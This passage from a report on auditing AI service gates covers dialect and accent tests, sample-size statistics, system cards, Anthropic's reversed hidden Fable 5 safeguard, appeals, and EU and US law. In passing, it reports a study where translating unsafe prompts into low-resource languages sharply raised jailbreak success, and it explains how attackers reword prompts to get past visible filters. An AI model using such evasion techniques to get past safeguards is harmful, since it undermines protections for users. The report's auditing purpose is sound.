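The wording can differ in more than dialect, however. Harvey and colleagues examined a collection of tweets in African American English that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. They also removed many swear words without being asked, and in more than 10 percent of pairs the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. A filter that flagged the originals more often might be reacting to the swearing.

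In their audit, Harvey and colleagues used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from a database compiled by linguists. They advise against asking a language model to write dialect, because language models tend to exaggerate its features. But the database lists 76 features for Appalachian English and only 32 for Chicano English, and many of the Chicano prompts came out identical to the standard ones, so a test that uses them can miss a real gap. Harvey and colleagues also caution that generated text can show bias against a dialect but is not direct evidence of how a service treats the people who speak it.

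Testers also have to choose how a prompt signals the user's identity, because different signals can have opposite effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two open-weight models. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive." In others, the user wrote in African American or Singaporean English without stating an identity. Stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate, while dialect reduced it to nearly zero.

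The refusals that Haq and Saldías attribute to safety filters reacting to identity words probably came from the models themselves, because they ran the models locally, apparently without a separate filter. Some of the drop in refusals may also be due to informality, because the African American English instruction began with "Yo," and there was no equally casual version in standard English.

For speech, a synthetic voice can read the same sentence in many accents. Most of the experiments in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) used such voices. To check the results, the researchers cloned the voices of an American, a British and an Indian speaker and used each clone to read 400 questions. The pattern of bias closely matched the earlier results. This is some evidence that the first voices were not unusual, but a clone is still synthetic, and one person cannot represent everyone with an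 Indian accent. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that simplified synthetic accents may not capture the diversity of real speakers.

Synthetic voices may not be available in some accents. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) reports that, of two commercial suppliers, ElevenLabs offered only Nigerian voices from Africa, and Speechify offered Kenyan, Nigerian and Tanzanian ones. Synthetic voices are useful for checking each new software version for sudden changes, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a service fails real speakers.

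### Recruited users, released samples and outside audits

Recruited users can test what generated prompts don't, including whether the pipeline accepts their browsers and network addresses and whether they have the patience to get through it. Harvey and colleagues call collecting text directly from speakers the gold standard. But people who are paid to finish a task may persist where a customer would leave. Recruiting only current customers also misses people who have given up on the service, so some participants should be recruited elsewhere, such as through disability organizations or community groups.

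An operator can study real traffic by letting through a small random share of the requests that a gate flags. Suppose a toxicity screen flags 20,000 requests from one group in a month. The operator releases a random 2 percent, or 400, and reviewers judge 100 of them legitimate. An estimated quarter of all flagged requests, about 5,000, were therefore false positives, with a 95 percent margin of about plus or minus 850. If another 95,000 legitimate requests passed, the false positive rate is about 5 percent.

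This method uses real requests and shows whether the core model would have helped the people who sent them. It misses anyone stopped at an earlier gate, and it is unsuitable where one wrong release could be disastrous, as with requests about dangerous pathogens. In such cases, reviewers can still judge a random sample of flagged requests without releasing them, which identifies false positives but doesn't show how good the missing answers would have been.

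Outside auditors can publish results that a company might prefer to keep private, but they usually see only what a customer sees. They can sometimes isolate a filter's effect by comparing models. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that put harmless academic questions to Claude Fable 5 and used Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. The results apply only to the classifier version running at the time.

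Auditors without automated access can also build a copy of a chatbot. Harvey and colleagues made a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions they found online, supposedly Amazon's. The two agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether to express uncertainty, but this is weaker evidence of similarity if most answers from both were confident. More importantly, a copy usually lacks the original's gates, and Harvey and colleagues advise against using one to judge anything that external safeguards are meant to control. Copies are more useful to an operator's own engineers, who can include the gates and change one component at a time.

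A complaints system costs less than any of these methods. But as Raman and colleagues point out, it depends on users recognizing a problem when it happens, so it will miss most silent exclusion.

### How many people to test

Suppose a service passes 95 percent of one group and 90 percent of another. The number of people needed in each group to detect the difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

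where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that a test of two equally served groups would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With pass rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the answer is about 430 people per group.

The number of people needed in each group depends heavily on the size of the gap. About 140 are enough to detect a gap between 95 and 85 percent, but detecting one between 95 and 92.5 percent takes almost 1,500. A test with 50 people per group can detect only very large gaps, so finding no significant gap in such a test is weak evidence that none exists.

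Asking fewer people to send more requests each helps only partly, because one person's results tend to be alike. If each person sends m requests and the correlation between any two results from the same person is r, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many requests as if all results were independent. With ten requests each and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the test would need about 240 people per group instead of 43. If a bot filter always rejects a person's browser, the correlation is 1 and the extra requests add no information.

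Matched texts need a smaller sample because only the pairs with different outcomes matter. Suppose 6 percent of pairs fail only in dialect, 1 percent fail only in standard English and 4 percent fail in both. The pass rates are again 90 and 95 percent, but about 220 pairs are enough.

### Why the gap between best and worst looks too large

Many audits compare several groups and report the difference between the best and worst results. Chance inflates this figure. Even if ten groups receive identical service, their results in a sample will differ by chance, and the auditor picks the two extremes after seeing them.

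Sabadin and colleagues simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10 percent. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst groups.

| Cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

An auditor who tested ten dialects with 100 cases each would therefore expect a gap of about nine points from a perfectly even filter.

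The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty, does not solve the problem. It resamples the collected data many times and reports the range that contains most of the resulting gaps. The gap is the best minus the worst, so it cannot be negative, and chance always pushes the range above zero. In the simulations, the bootstrap's 95 percent interval never included a true gap of zero and included a true gap of ten points only 64 to 76 percent of the time.

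The protocol that Sabadin and colleagues published in October 2026 uses a permutation test instead. The auditor pools all the results, shuffles them among the groups while keeping each group's size the same, and calculates the gap between the best and worst groups. The average gap over thousands of shuffles is the gap to expect if the groups were served equally. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If several cases come from one person or one sentence template, the auditor shuffles them as a block.

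The correction changed some of the paper's own results. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model had a gap of 11.2 points between languages in the share of harmless sentences it flagged. Chance would have produced a gap of about 11.6 points even if the model had served every language equally, so this result is not evidence of unequal treatment. The gap in the share of hateful sentences missed was 68.6 points, compared with an expected 23.5, which is too large a difference for chance to explain. The expected gap was so large because each language had only about 20 templates for hateful sentences, and adding more sentences from the same templates would have reduced it only slightly.

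The protocol also reports the excess, which is the observed gap minus the expected gap. This is a useful check, but it can understate a real gap. Suppose two groups of 100 have true error rates of 10 and 20 percent. The observed gap would average about 10 points and the expected gap about 4, leaving an excess of about 6. The protocol therefore also requires the error rate and confidence interval for each group.

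*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) offers a measure that uses every group, not just the two extremes. The paper shows that the observed variance between groups is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so an auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. With 100 cases per group and error rates near 10 percent, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 5 points, the corrected variance is 25 − 9 = 16, and the true standard deviation is about 4 points.

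Bootstrapping a confidence interval adds more sampling noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too and call the result the double-corrected estimator. On a widely used income dataset, uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, and the corrected one did not. The correction also makes it less tempting to drop small groups from an audit for having noisy results.

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, with ten groups and a usual error rate of 10 percent, testing about 200 cases per group can reveal that one group's error rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per group. False positives and false negatives each need their own cases, so an audit of both needs twice as many.

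### Reading the results for three gates

The next table gives invented results for a spoken health-advice service with a bot filter, a speech recognizer and a toxicity screen. Five hundred people from each group made one legitimate attempt each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legitimate attempts | 500 | 500 |
| Blocked by the bot filter | 10 | 40 |
| Reached the recognizer | 490 | 460 |
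| Transcript changed the meaning | 20 | 69 |
| Blocked by the toxicity screen | 9 | 18 |
| Reached the core model | 481 | 442 |
| Got a useful answer | 450 | 395 |
| Success rate in the model's logs | 93.6% | 89.4% |
| End-to-end success rate | 90.0% | 79.0% |

The end-to-end gap is 11 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 6.6 to 15.4. The auditor chose these two groups in advance, so the gap needs no correction for picking the most extreme groups. The gap in the model's logs is only about 4 points.

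Group B had 55 more failures than group A. The bot filter accounts for 30 of them, the toxicity screen for 9 and the core model for 16. Most of the extra failures at the toxicity screen and the core model began with the recognizer, which garbled more of group B's transcripts. In both groups, the toxicity screen blocked about 1 percent of correct transcripts and about 20 percent of garbled ones, while the core model helped with 95 percent of the correct transcripts and about half of the garbled ones. An operator who saw only the failure counts for each stage might plan to retrain the model and overlook the recognizer.

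Bypass tests can check this explanation. These results are also invented.

| Gate bypassed | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.0% | 79.0% | 11.0 |
| Bot filter | 91.8% | 85.8% | 6.0 |
| Speech recognizer | 92.2% | 86.6% | 5.6 |
| Toxicity screen | 91.4% | 81.2% | 10.2 |
| Bot filter and recognizer | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0.0 |

Bypassing the toxicity screen barely changes the gap, even though the screen blocks group B twice as often. The operator should leave the screen in place and work on the other two gates, since repairing either would remove about half the gap.

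A live service can't simply remove its bot filter, and human transcripts are too slow. The bypass results are an upper limit on what a repair could achieve. The operator would still have to test how close a better recognizer or a second chance for flagged visitors comes to that limit, and whether more bots get in.

### What developers publish

Developers of leading models publish reports called system cards, but many of the tests in them leave out the filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on difficult conversations drawn from real use, which OpenAI ran without system-level safeguards to make sure that the model's own behavior was good enough. Its tests of attempts to trick the model into harmful answers also left out the classifiers that protect the live service.

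Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 takes the same approach in its main tests of harmful and harmless requests. The low refusal rate it reports for harmless requests on sensitive topics therefore applies only to the model, and users of the live service could have more of these requests blocked.

Testing the model alone is useful because the model's own behavior is the remaining protection if a filter fails. In a combined test, a strong filter could hide the model's weaknesses.

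In its chapter on cybersecurity, Anthropic reports how much purely defensive work its classifiers would block. It took a sample of real requests to older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic divides the results by type of task, so readers can't tell whether the classifiers block more work by, for example, programmers who write in Hindi.

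At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic also said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate could still be much higher for some groups of users. If biologists accounted for 2 percent of sessions and the safeguards triggered in 80 percent of theirs, those sessions would add only 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

Research guidance also tends to focus on testing components separately. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) is designed to evaluate fairness in realistic applications, and it gives errors in areas such as medicine more weight than those in news summaries. This weighting would suit a pipeline test, because losing a health answer matters more than losing a film recommendation, but the test questions go straight to the models. In their protocol, Sabadin and colleagues call for measuring false positives and false negatives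 in every language, but for one moderation system at a time. Harvey and colleagues test an assembled chatbot but don't identify which part failed.

### Who should run the tests

The deployer, the company that runs the service, is best placed to test the whole pipeline because it chooses the bot filter, the recognizer and the thresholds, and can reach its users. The model maker usually cannot see those choices, but it can test the gates it supplies, such as misuse classifiers, and publish their error rates by language and other relevant groups. It should also return a clear code whenever one of its gates acts, so that the deployer can tell a block from a refusal by the model. A model maker that runs its own app, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, is responsible for both jobs.

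Raman and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. They want model providers to study how development choices affect fairness and to disclose which companies use their models. Deployers would evaluate the service in context and disclose how people use it. Without a record of who supplies what, each company can blame another for a failure. Disclosure also helps auditors notice when many services depend on one faulty component.

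A small company cannot recruit 430 people from each of ten groups. But thousands of services use the same few recognizers and bot filters, so one large test by a supplier could serve them all. The small company could then run a modest test to check for failures caused by its particular combination of recognizers and filters.

### Practical objections

Recruited participants can state their race, disability or first language, which lets operators compare groups without any data about customers. Operators often say they cannot make these comparisons because they don't know such things about their users. Other comparisons use information the operator already has, such as browser type, language setting or whether many people share an address.

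Some operators instead infer group membership, for example from names or neighborhoods. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that errors in the inferred probabilities bias the measured gap, and gives a way to calculate a plausible range for that bias. If the errors are unrelated to success, they hide part of the gap. For example, if the two groups in the health-advice example were the same size and the operator assigned 20 percent of each to the wrong group, the 11-point gap would appear as 6.6 points. If the errors are related to success, the gap can look too large.

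Collecting group labels can also endanger people. Raman and colleagues note that noncitizens and queer users may be at greater risk of surveillance if a company records or infers who they are. They recommend collecting as few attributes as possible and keeping the data and its analysis separate from the rest of the business.

Testing seven gates requires only eight arrangements to start with, the full system and one with each gate bypassed, rather than all 128 combinations of gates on and off. If the separate effects do not roughly add up to the whole gap, testers can bypass the gates they most suspect in pairs. Testers also need to limit the number of groups they compare, but some combinations are worth including. On Rufus, for example, dialect and typos together did more damage than either alone.

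Operators also fear that published error rates will help people evade the gates, which is a reasonable concern about false negatives. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little online text raised the success rate of attacks on one widely used model from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Attackers could use a public table of missed attacks by language to decide where to start, so an operator could give those figures to auditors in confidence until it has fixed the weakness.

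Operators can publish a filter's false positive rates by group and keep its exact thresholds and detection methods private. The rates are much less useful to an attacker, because knowing that a filter wrongly blocks 8 percent of the people in one group and 2 percent in another does not reveal its rules or how to get around them.

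## Notice, appeal and legal duties

An operator can publish a gate's error rates without ever telling individual users that the gate has acted on them. People can learn from a published policy that a gate exists, but they need a notice to know that it has just affected their own request. They can then rephrase the request, discount the answer, go elsewhere or complain. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that it described publicly but hid from the people it affected, and it reversed that decision within two days.

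### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage on "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models) from the 319-page system card that Anthropic published with Fable 5 on June 9. The passage covered requests about pre-training pipelines, the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and AI chip design. Flagged biology requests went visibly to an Opus model, but Fable would handle these requests itself and give less effective help without telling the user.

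Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behavior in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small set of parameters instead of retraining the whole model. The last two change the core model, so a person's words could reach the model intact and still get a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic also disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

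The company said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The burden on those few customers could still be heavy. If each sent an average amount of traffic and together they accounted for all the flagged requests, the safeguard would weaken at least 30 percent of their answers. The share would be lower if they sent more traffic than average.

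Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that protest began within hours. Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere, which would increase the imbalance of power. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters on biology and cybersecurity, and asked why the filter on AI research was not visible too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the restriction legitimate and the secrecy a serious mistake.

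On June 10 Anthropic told reporters it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. The restriction stayed in place, but flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API developers would receive a reason. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company later added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

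*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for originally choosing a hidden classifier. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard because they learn from each notice that an attempt failed and can reword it until one succeeds. A visible classifier therefore has to catch the rewordings too, which takes longer to build and may require a wider margin around the forbidden topic. A hidden classifier gives attackers no such signal, and Anthropic said it could target one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

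The trade-off depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a hidden classifier wrongly weakens 50 legitimate requests a month, and a visible one with a wider margin wrongly reroutes 400. The hidden one does less harm to legitimate users only if

50 × c(hidden) < 400 × c(visible)

where each c is the average cost of one error. In this invented example, a hidden error would have to cost less than eight times as much as a visible one. A visible error usually costs a somewhat weaker answer and the time to edit a message. After a hidden error, an engineer might spend days looking for a fault in code that the model had been steered to write badly, or a researcher might publish a test of Fable without knowing that the safeguard had changed the results. The ratio could easily exceed eight.

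The comparison also leaves out people whose requests the safeguard never affected. Once a company says it may secretly weaken answers in a field, anyone working in that field has reason to suspect that an ordinary bad answer was weakened on purpose. Lambert wrote of being unable to trust the model for professional work building models.

Secrecy probably offers limited protection against a determined competitor. A laboratory can send the same task to two models, or run the code it receives and measure how well it performs. This is slower than reading a notice, but a well-funded laboratory has the resources to do it. Legitimate users who don't know that a gate acted on their input can't report its mistakes, so the only evidence for the claim of "very few false positives" is the company's own measurements.

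Anthropic warned in June that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. It is hard to tell whether making the safeguard visible increased false positives. In September Anthropic listed frontier development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, while its *Refusals and fallback* refers to low "volumes" of false positives. Neither page gives a figure, and a category can have a low volume because few people send such requests, even if the classifier wrongly flags a large share of them.

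Cybersecurity provides a clearer example of a visible filter with a wide safety margin. Anthropic accepted that its classifiers for Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign work. But it attributed the wide margin to the model's greater capability, so the example doesn't show that visibility caused it.

The argument for secrecy is weakest when the gate blocks a request outright. An attacker whose bot receives an error page already knows that the visit failed, so the message "we blocked this visit as suspected automation" reveals little more. A notice reveals much more when the gate returns a weakened answer, but that is also when a legitimate user most needs one. A reasonable compromise is to name the category that triggered the gate and withhold the score and the exact rule. The operator can then slow down or review accounts that keep sending flagged requests.

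Notice also has to reach the affected person. Anthropic's API returns a category and an explanation to the app that sent the request, and the app's developer decides whether to display them. Both fields are empty if the refusal fits none of the named categories. After a fallback to a weaker model, the API can send later messages straight to that model for about an hour. Those replies include the model's name but no new marker for the switch. An app that checks only for the marker would notify the user just once, so developers should label every answer with the model that wrote it.

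### What a usable appeal needs

An appeal helps people only if they know what to contest, can file the appeal without going through the filter that wrongly blocked them, and get a decision from a human while it still matters.

The notice has to give a specific reason. An uploaded document can trigger a fallback, so a user who is told only "biology" may end up editing a harmless question. The notice should state whether the classifier flagged the message or a file, even if it doesn't quote the passage.

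A human reviewer also needs the original input and the authority to reverse the decision. If a speech recognizer turned a harmless question into a threatening one, a reviewer who reads only the transcript will confirm the mistake. Anthropic invites users to report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. This may help future users, but it does not guarantee the person who reports a block a decision on their own request.

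The right time limit depends on the decision. Someone asking how many paracetamol tablets are safe needs another route to an answer within seconds, such as a pharmacist's number, because a review next week would come too late. A person who has lost an account can wait a few days. The limit should apply to the operator as well as the user. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users that response times are longer than normal and promises a reply as soon as possible, but sets no deadline.

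Account bans are the only kind of gate for which Anthropic publishes appeal figures. A ban stops every later request from that account before it reaches the model. The figures appear in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and its previous report.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

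Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed about 3.5 percent of those bans and got about 0.4 percent overturned. Neither percentage measures how many bans were wrong. The number of mistaken bans would be 42,000 if every user who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and about 1.2 million if those users were wrongly banned as often as the ones who appealed. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because people who run thousands of fake accounts rarely appeal, though some legitimate users don't appeal either. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

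### Appeals that exclude people again

In May 2026, a user named Seamus posted *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026) on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. Seamus reported receiving an email saying that Anthropic had paused a Claude account because it appeared to belong to a child. Restoring the account required an age check, which never recognized Seamus's face and reported only that it had failed to determine an age. The link to the check would expire after 28 days, and Seamus expected to lose the account permanently, along with its saved chats and memory.

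One post can't establish why the check failed or how often this happens. But it shows that an appeal can depend on a second automated check that makes its own errors, and that a user's deadline can get closer while the software fails. A person who can't see the screen may also find it hard to center their face in front of a camera.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people who use all their attempts at the identity check without passing can contact the company through a form. The form for appealing a ban requires the user to log in with the banned account, which works for most people but not for someone who has also lost access to their email.

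ChatGPT users can verify their age with a government ID instead of a selfie, but OpenAI says the ID check also compares the document's photo with a selfie. A person whose face the software can't match might therefore fail both checks unless staff make an exception. In most countries, an adult who fails keeps the under-18 version, but OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that the law in some locations requires users to verify their age before they can continue.

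An operator that accepts either of two kinds of proof can exclude far fewer adults than one that requires both. Suppose 10 percent of wrongly flagged adults can't pass a selfie check and 10 percent have no accepted document. If the two problems are independent, accepting either proof excludes 1 percent, and requiring both excludes 19 percent. If the same people have both problems, 10 percent fail under either rule, and they would need a third route, such as a video call with trained staff or confirmation from a bank or school that already has their age on record.

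Some appeals require the applicant to belong to an institution. For example, an independent scientist cannot use Anthropic's program for loosening its biology safeguards. The operator could instead accept a sponsor, such as a professional society or a university, that agrees to supervise the work. This would keep some control over dangerous uses without requiring the scientist to have an employer.

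### Reasons and human review in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty of notice. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a service removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and the ways to seek redress. Article 20 requires online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone. Most small companies are exempt from the complaints rule.

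These duties plainly apply to a toxicity screen on a social network, but it is less clear whether they apply to a gate in front of an AI model. Anthropic publishes reports under the act for "certain features of Claude.ai", so it accepts that the law covers part of its service. Features that let users share their work publicly are the most likely to be covered. Storing a private chat also resembles hosting, but a fallback doesn't remove anything the user posted. Article 17 probably doesn't cover a bot filter that turns away an anonymous visitor, because the article concerns decisions about users' content and applies only if the service knows how to contact them.

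The act also requires annual reports on automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. This is close to the reporting needed to expose filters that are less accurate for some languages, but it leaves out dialects and languages such as Arabic that have no official status in the EU.

The General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data whether or not a service hosts content. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person consented, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as the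 decision if another company relies heavily on it. Article 22 could therefore cover a supplier of bot or age scores. The requirement of a significant effect, which also applies to platform moderation, is harder to meet. Losing an account that someone needs for work might qualify, but having one question rerouted probably would not.

The EU AI Act adds little for most filters. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require notice that a filter has acted. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain significant decisions based on high-risk systems, which the act lists by use, such as hiring, education and access to public benefits. Neither a chatbot's toxicity filter nor ordinary platform moderation is on the list. Software that estimates age from a face might be, because the list includes systems that use biometric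 data to sort people by protected characteristics. The act originally set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them.

The act also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers the EU code of practice on those duties and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Both sets of rules give companies reasons to add misuse classifiers, but neither requires a company to tell users when a classifier acts on their input.

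### Accessibility rules

Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has applied to listed consumer services, including banking, e-books and online shopping. The identification and security functions of these services must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. A bank or shop that puts a CAPTCHA in front of its AI assistant must therefore make the CAPTCHA accessible. Standalone chatbots are not listed, but one that sells subscriptions to consumers could count as e-commerce. It is unclear how far the duty would then extend beyond sign-up and payment. The Act does not cover moderation decisions themselves, but it can apply to customer complaint forms.

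In the United States, the legal duty to make a service accessible depends on who runs it. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers federal agencies' technology. A 2024 Justice Department rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, by deadlines that depend on population size. The rule includes content supplied by contractors, so a city can't avoid it by buying its bot filter from another company. For private companies, the act covers "places of public accommodation". Federal courts disagree about whether a business that exists only online is one, so it is unsettled whether the act applies to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

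A service can comply with accessibility rules and still exclude people. WCAG allows a CAPTCHA if the site also offers a version for a different sense, so an image puzzle with an audio alternative meets that requirement even though some deafblind people can use neither. If a service normally requires speech, the European act's functional criteria call for a way to operate it without vocal input. A person who stammers can then type, but the criteria set no limit on the speech recognizer's word error rate.

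### Discrimination law

EU law on racial discrimination applies more directly to gates because it covers services offered to the public, whatever technology they use. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination, even when it is unintended. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and the operator cannot justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive can therefore apply in principle to a platform's moderation and to a gate in front of an AI model.

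An electricity company in Bulgaria, CHEZ, mounted its meters about six meters up in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering. Elsewhere, it put them at reading height. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the Race Equality Directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbors. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the measure was justified. A filter that treats everyone on a shared network as suspect is similar, although no ruling establishes that the same reasoning would apply.

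A claimant would have to connect dialect or internet address to ethnic origin, because neither is a protected characteristic in itself. A matched test of a gate could supply evidence of that connection. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the directive shifts the burden of proof to the operator. The EU has no equivalent directive on disability or age in consumer services, so those claims depend largely on national law.

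US federal law protects people less against unintended racial disparities than against intentional discrimination. Section 1981, a civil rights law that covers private contracts, requires proof of intentional discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programs that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under it over unequal effects alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its Title VI rules against such effects. If a toxicity screen wrongly blocked a speaker of African American English, that person would therefore struggle to bring a federal claim without evidence that the operator meant to discriminate. Disabled users have a stronger claim where the Americans with Disabilities Act applies, because it can require reasonable changes to a service even if nobody intended to exclude them.
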